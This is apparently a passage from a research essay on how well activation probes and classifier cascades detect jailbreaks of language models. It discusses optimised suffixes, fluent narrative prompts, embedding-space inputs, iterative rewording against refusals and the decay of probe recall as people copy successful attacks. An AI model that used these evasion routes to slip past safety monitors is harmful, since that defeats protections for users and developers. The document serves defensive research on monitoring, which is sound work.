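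The proof adapts the one by Nikolaou and colleagues to the distance between a steered activation and the activation for some other prompt. It covers random directions and directions computed by subtracting averages, as Zhao and colleagues did. Someone could choose a direction that forces a match at one token, but the activations would then almost surely differ at the next.

They also looked for matching prompts in three open models. The algorithm that recovers text from activations found none, and prompts assembled from the nearest tokens did not reproduce the steered replies. They conclude that steering a model into a behaviour doesn't show that a user could get the same behaviour by typing. The theorem doesn't cover embedding-space attacks, but the counting argument applies to them too, since a freely chosen vector will almost surely not be in the table of token vectors.

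An attacker doesn't need an exact match, though. Suppose text could reach only the points 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on along a line. No prompt would reach 0.005 exactly, but some prompt would come within 0.005 of it, and the probe and the model's later layers would probably respond to both points in nearly the same way. A defender needs to know how close text can come to an activation that evades the probe and still leads to harmful output, and the theorem doesn't address this. Mishra and colleagues found nothing close in their searches, but they tried only two methods.

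Excluding unreachable activations would also rule out some of the defender's own evidence. The reply-inversion results, which are the main causal support for the judgement version, come from steering. If embedding-space attacks are irrelevant to real use because no text produces those states, the same objection applies to steered models. A defender who wants to keep the steering results would have to argue that steered activations stay close enough to natural ones, and an attacker could say the same about the activations from some embedding-space inputs.

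The definition is also too broad to save the claim. Bailey and colleagues lowered the recall of every probe with inputs made of real text, which the definition counts as reachable.

### Fluent text

A defender can check fluency from the text alone, for instance by measuring how improbable each word is under a language model. A developer could enforce it by refusing gibberish, though this would inconvenience people who paste in logs or unusual code. But fluency doesn't separate the jailbreaks that probes catch from those they miss.

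In the Gemini experiments of Kramár and colleagues, one test set contained harmful requests about cyberattacks combined with publicly known jailbreaks, including optimised suffixes. Another contained fluent narrative prompts that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written around such requests. The table gives the share of each set that each classifier missed.

| Classifier | Known jailbreaks missed | Fluent narrative prompts missed |
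|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6% | 33.9% |

Four of the five classifiers missed more of the fluent narrative prompts than of the known jailbreaks, and the selected probe missed about 18 times as many. Some of the gap may come from how the team built the sets. An automatic grader confirmed that the narrative prompts led to harmful replies, but the team describes no such check for the known jailbreaks. That set may therefore include failed attempts, which Luo and colleagues found easier to detect than successful ones. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that fluent jailbreaks are the ones that show in a model's activations.

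The attacker's situation doesn't require fluency either. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask researchers to justify each restriction they place on an attacker by pointing to a real case. Someone who wears a disguise to fool a face-recognition camera may also have to get past a guard, so it is realistic to require that the disguise look like a real face. A jailbreak prompt usually doesn't have to get past a person before it reaches the model.

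### Selected with feedback from the detector

The remaining definition counts a jailbreak as natural if nobody used a detector's scores or decisions to choose it. Gilmer and colleagues give a reason this should matter. Any method of producing attacks that doesn't depend on the defender's model defines a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can train on a sample of them and expect to do about as well on new inputs from the same method as on the sample. If the method does depend on the defender's model, retraining the detector changes the inputs that follow, so there is no fixed distribution to learn. This fits Bailey and colleagues' retraining experiment, in which each new detector caught all the old attacks but missed the next one.

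The table sorts the main results by fluency and selection. Percentages are the shares that detectors caught. They come from different models and thresholds, so only large differences mean much.

| | Not selected against the detector | Selected against the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | PAIR rewrites: 95% from the reply, 64% from the prompt. Persuasion prompts: 42% to 75% from the prompt. Narrative prompts on Gemini: 58% from the prompt | No clean measurement |
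| Not required to be fluent | GCG suffixes: 96% from the reply, 92% from the prompt | Text inputs: recall fell for every probe. Embedding-space inputs: recall often fell to 0% |

Whether inputs were selected to evade the detector explains this evidence better than whether they were fluent. Among inputs not selected to evade it, the fluent ones were, if anything, harder to catch. Among inputs with no fluency requirement, the detector caught nearly all of those not selected to evade it, but sometimes none of those that were.

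The missing measurement is a serious gap, because a fluent jailbreak refined against a detector is probably the case that matters most in practice. The narrative prompts come closest to this case. Kramár and colleagues first built a more elaborate system that let the writing model retry with feedback on whether each attempt had succeeded. It did not do significantly better than asking once, so feedback might add little when the prompts are already fluent. The team had also used an automated search to improve the writing model's instructions, so even the simpler prompts involved some selection.

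Defining natural jailbreaks by selection has two weaknesses. Like authorship, selection describes the history of a text, so the same string can be natural when one person types it and unnatural when another does. The reasoning of Gilmer and colleagues also supports only the weaker claim that, for each method of attack, a defender can train a suitable detector after seeing samples, provided the activations contain a signal it can learn. The common-detector version needs one detector that already works on methods nobody has thought of.

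### Reasons to accept the limit

Scientific claims often hold only within a range. A spring stretches in proportion to its load until the load permanently deforms it, and engineers use the rule anyway. If harmful output and some pattern of activations go together in a language model, training produced that association, and training doesn't determine what happens on inputs unlike any the model has seen. Limiting the claim to inputs like the training data would therefore have a rationale independent of detectors.

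Limiting the claim to inputs like those a model was trained on is difficult because models go through several kinds of training. Their original training text includes stories, arguments and long technical discussions, so role-play and persuasion are well within its range. A claim limited to that range still has to account for the persuasion prompts that Zhao and colleagues' detector often missed. Safety training covers a narrower range, and a successful jailbreak is by definition a case where that training didn't generalise. A claim limited to inputs on which safety training worked would cover hardly any jailbreaks.

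In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that people who attack machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics. Computing gradients means calculating how each small change to an input would alter a model's output, which normally requires a copy of the model. In a 2023 talk about the work, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they had searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients.

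They also examined phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) on which a company's commercial detector had been uncertain. There were about 9,000 in July 2022 alone. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that had been known for decades. Probes often fail in a similar way, on new styles of text that nobody designed to evade them.

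These findings are older than most work on jailbreaks, and attackers who succeed unnoticed don't appear in incident databases. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

Attackers can also select inputs without gradients. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Bailey and colleagues also lowered recall with text inputs found without gradients, although their search used the probe's scores and the model's output probabilities. The evidence about real attackers is therefore a reason to discount attacks that need a copy of the model, but it does not show that attackers don't select inputs.

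### "Must" and "usually"

The claim that harm must show in a model's activations covers every harmful output. Once a search has found a text that evades a probe, anyone can paste it into a chat window, and the activations will be the same as they were during the search. A defender of the claim can exclude that text only by pointing to something in the text itself, and fluency, the obvious candidate, doesn't work. Limiting the claim to jailbreaks that people produce without feedback from a detector turns it into a claim about frequency, that a good detector catches most of them.

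This is a respectable empirical claim, but it doesn't support Zou and colleagues' argument that guarding one internal state would protect against attacks not yet invented. New methods may not share a regularity found among today's jailbreaks.

People who download a model's weights can feed it any vectors they like, but they rarely need to do so to evade a detector, because they can choose not to run it. A probe therefore protects a model only when someone other than the user controls the computer. Circuit breaking, by contrast, changes the weights themselves, so embedding-space attacks on it are a fair test for openly released models.

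Selection also happens without anyone intending it. People who share jailbreaks pass on the ones that worked, reword the ones that failed, and drop the ones that stop working. When the system blocks whatever a probe flags, a jailbreak works only if it gets past the probe. *DoubtProbe* describes the usual outside user as able to submit any text and see the final outcome, but none of the detector's internals. Seeing the outcome is enough for this kind of selection, even if the user doesn't know a detector exists.

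A probe's recall can fall quickly when people copy the jailbreaks that work. Suppose 1,000 jailbreaks would succeed against an unprotected model. A probe catches 99% of the 900 in one style and 50% of the 100 in another, so its overall recall is 94%, and 9 of the first style and 50 of the second still succeed. If people copy those, the next wave is about 15% the first style and 85% the second, and recall falls to 57%. Another round brings it to about 50%, even though nobody has seen a score and the probe has not changed.

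The selection definition would then describe jailbreaks as they were before the developer turned the probe on. A developer who measures recall on jailbreaks collected before then will overestimate how well the probe protects the system a few months later, unless they keep adding newly successful jailbreaks to the training data. Retraining helps more here than in Bailey and colleagues' experiment, because people invent new styles more slowly than a search produces new inputs.

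One of their negative results is also encouraging for defenders. They looked for a single piece of text that would evade a probe when added to many different requests, and found none that worked. The text inputs that did lower recall were each specific to one request, so people could not share them the way they share role-play templates.

### Ten attempts at 90% detection

Even a stable detection rate gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose a probe catches 90% of one person's jailbreaks, each attempt is independent, and any jailbreak it misses gets a harmful answer. The chance that it catches all of ten attempts is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so there is a 65% chance that it misses at least one. After 22 attempts, that chance is 90%.

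Real attempts are rarely independent. A person who sends slight variations on one prompt tends to get the same result each time. The table compares different assumptions, all with 90% detection on the first attempt.

| How attempts relate | At least one of ten unseen | All ten unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | 0.00000001% |
| The probe always catches half of all methods and catches the other half 80% of the time | 45% | 0.000005% |
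| The probe always catches 90% of methods and never catches the rest | 10% | 10% |
| Each refusal teaches the person something, and detection falls by five points per attempt | 98% | 0.0004% |

In the middle two rows, the person keeps using one method. Correlation between attempts then makes it less likely that at least one gets through, but more likely that all of them do. If the probe never catches 10% of methods, a person who picks one of those can ask as many harmful questions as they like. Universal jailbreaks are dangerous for this reason, which is also why Anthropic's tests use eight questions instead of one. A person who tries ten different methods again has a 65% chance of getting at least one attempt through.

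A developer can also act on the failed attempts, since the probe flags nine of every ten independent attempts on average. If the developer closes an account at its first flag, the person gets an unflagged answer only when the first attempt succeeds, which happens 10% of the time. If the developer waits for three flags, the chance rises to $1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$. The person can also raise the chance by opening more accounts. With five accounts that each close at the first flag, it is 41%.

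Closing accounts at the first flag is harsh when false alarms are common. A harmless user who starts 500 conversations a year has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm that year if the probe wrongly flags 1% of conversations, and a 39% chance if it wrongly flags 0.1%. A developer therefore needs either a much lower false-positive rate or a further check before acting on a flag.

### Probes in production

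The experience of companies that run probes suggests that ordinary changes in traffic can harm a probe's performance as much as clever attackers can. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of ordinary code. The probes in the table below missed between 8.6% and 13.7% of short attacks.

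| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (learns how much weight to give each token) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Probes that take the highest score avoid the dilution that makes averaging fail, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless token triggers such a probe once in ten million times, a 1,000-token prompt triggers it about 0.01% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 9% of the time. The selected probe combines a learned weighting with a maximum over short windows, and it did well on both kinds of prompt.

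Its success on long prompts shows that the model's activations still contained a usable signal when the other probes failed, which supports the limited claim. But nobody had optimised those prompts to evade a probe, so limiting the claim to natural jailbreaks would not have protected a developer who deployed the averaging probe. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, cutting its misses to 1.3%, but at 22 times the training cost.

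Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks that adapt to the defence. On the known jailbreaks, the best balanced classifiers still missed more than 1%, and the one probe that missed less flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

Both companies pair their probes with a language model that reads the text. In Google's version, prompts with low probe scores pass, those with high scores are flagged, and only those in between go to Gemini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash checking about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

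Cunningham and colleagues found a further reason to combine probes with text classifiers. A probe's ranking of jailbreak attempts agreed less with a text classifier's ranking than two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. All the classifiers were trained on the same data, so the probe was probably using something in the activations that the text classifiers did not pick up. Averaging the probe with a small text classifier worked better than either alone.

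In their final system, the decision on an exchange that the probe has flagged depends on a weighted sum of the probe's and the text classifier's raw scores, before squashing:

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{text}}.$$

If the probe gives 1 and the text classifier gives −2, the sum is 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35, which the squashing function turns into 0.41. A strongly negative text classifier score can outweigh a mildly positive probe score. During a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the text classifier, and the system refused 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 further checks and 500 refusals. A developer could not refuse every exchange the probe flags but can check them all, so the probe can run at a lower threshold and miss less.

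Testers then spent about 1,700 hours attacking this system, in roughly 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions, and it took 30 hours to find. No attack got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The testers could react to refusals, so their attempts involved some selection. This is some of the best evidence that probes remain useful against people who adapt, though it concerns the whole system and not the probe alone.

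The comparison with older systems is less certain. An earlier system without probes had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, or 0.0187 per thousand, compared with 0.005 per thousand for the new one. If the new system were no better than the old one, and vulnerabilities were found independently, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding at most one in 198,000 attempts.

### Which attackers the limited claim covers

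Apruzzese and colleagues argue that most attackers have limited knowledge, so a defence that works only against such attackers still has value. How useful the limited claim is therefore depends on who is attacking.

| Attacker | Access and feedback | Use of the limited claim |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who asks plainly or copies a well-known jailbreak | Text only, few attempts | High, if the probe's training data covers the style and length of the prompt |
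| Someone who keeps rewording after refusals | Text only, sees which attempts got through | Moderate, and better if the developer tracks repeated flags |
| A community that shares what works | Pools the successes of many people | Falls over time unless the developer retrains |
| An expert with automated tools and an API | Many attempts, quick feedback | Low for the probe alone, though a second classifier and limits on accounts raise the cost |
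| Someone running an open model | Weights, activations and any detector | None, since they can switch the detector off |

A developer can move some attackers up the table by giving them less feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues report that Facebook's spam detection uses several layers of checks and delays its decision, so a spammer has trouble learning which change to a message affected the result. A chatbot developer has less room to do this, because a user finds out at once if the chatbot blocks a harmful answer, and gets the answer if the chatbot only records the flag.

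Gilmer and colleagues note that companies often deploy statistical malware detectors on the assumption that a motivated attacker can fool them. The detectors are still useful because they catch known families of malware from unsophisticated attackers and send suspicious files to the right experts. Probes could be useful against jailbreaks in the same way, even if no necessity claim is true.

A claim limited to natural jailbreaks is least useful against the attackers who have the most reason to persist. A bored teenager will probably give up after a few refusals, whereas a group that wants help with a weapon may be willing to work for 30 hours. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the human effort. Published recall figures for probes have the same gap. They measure the share of a test set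 that a probe caught, usually without an estimate of how long a capable person would need to find something it misses.
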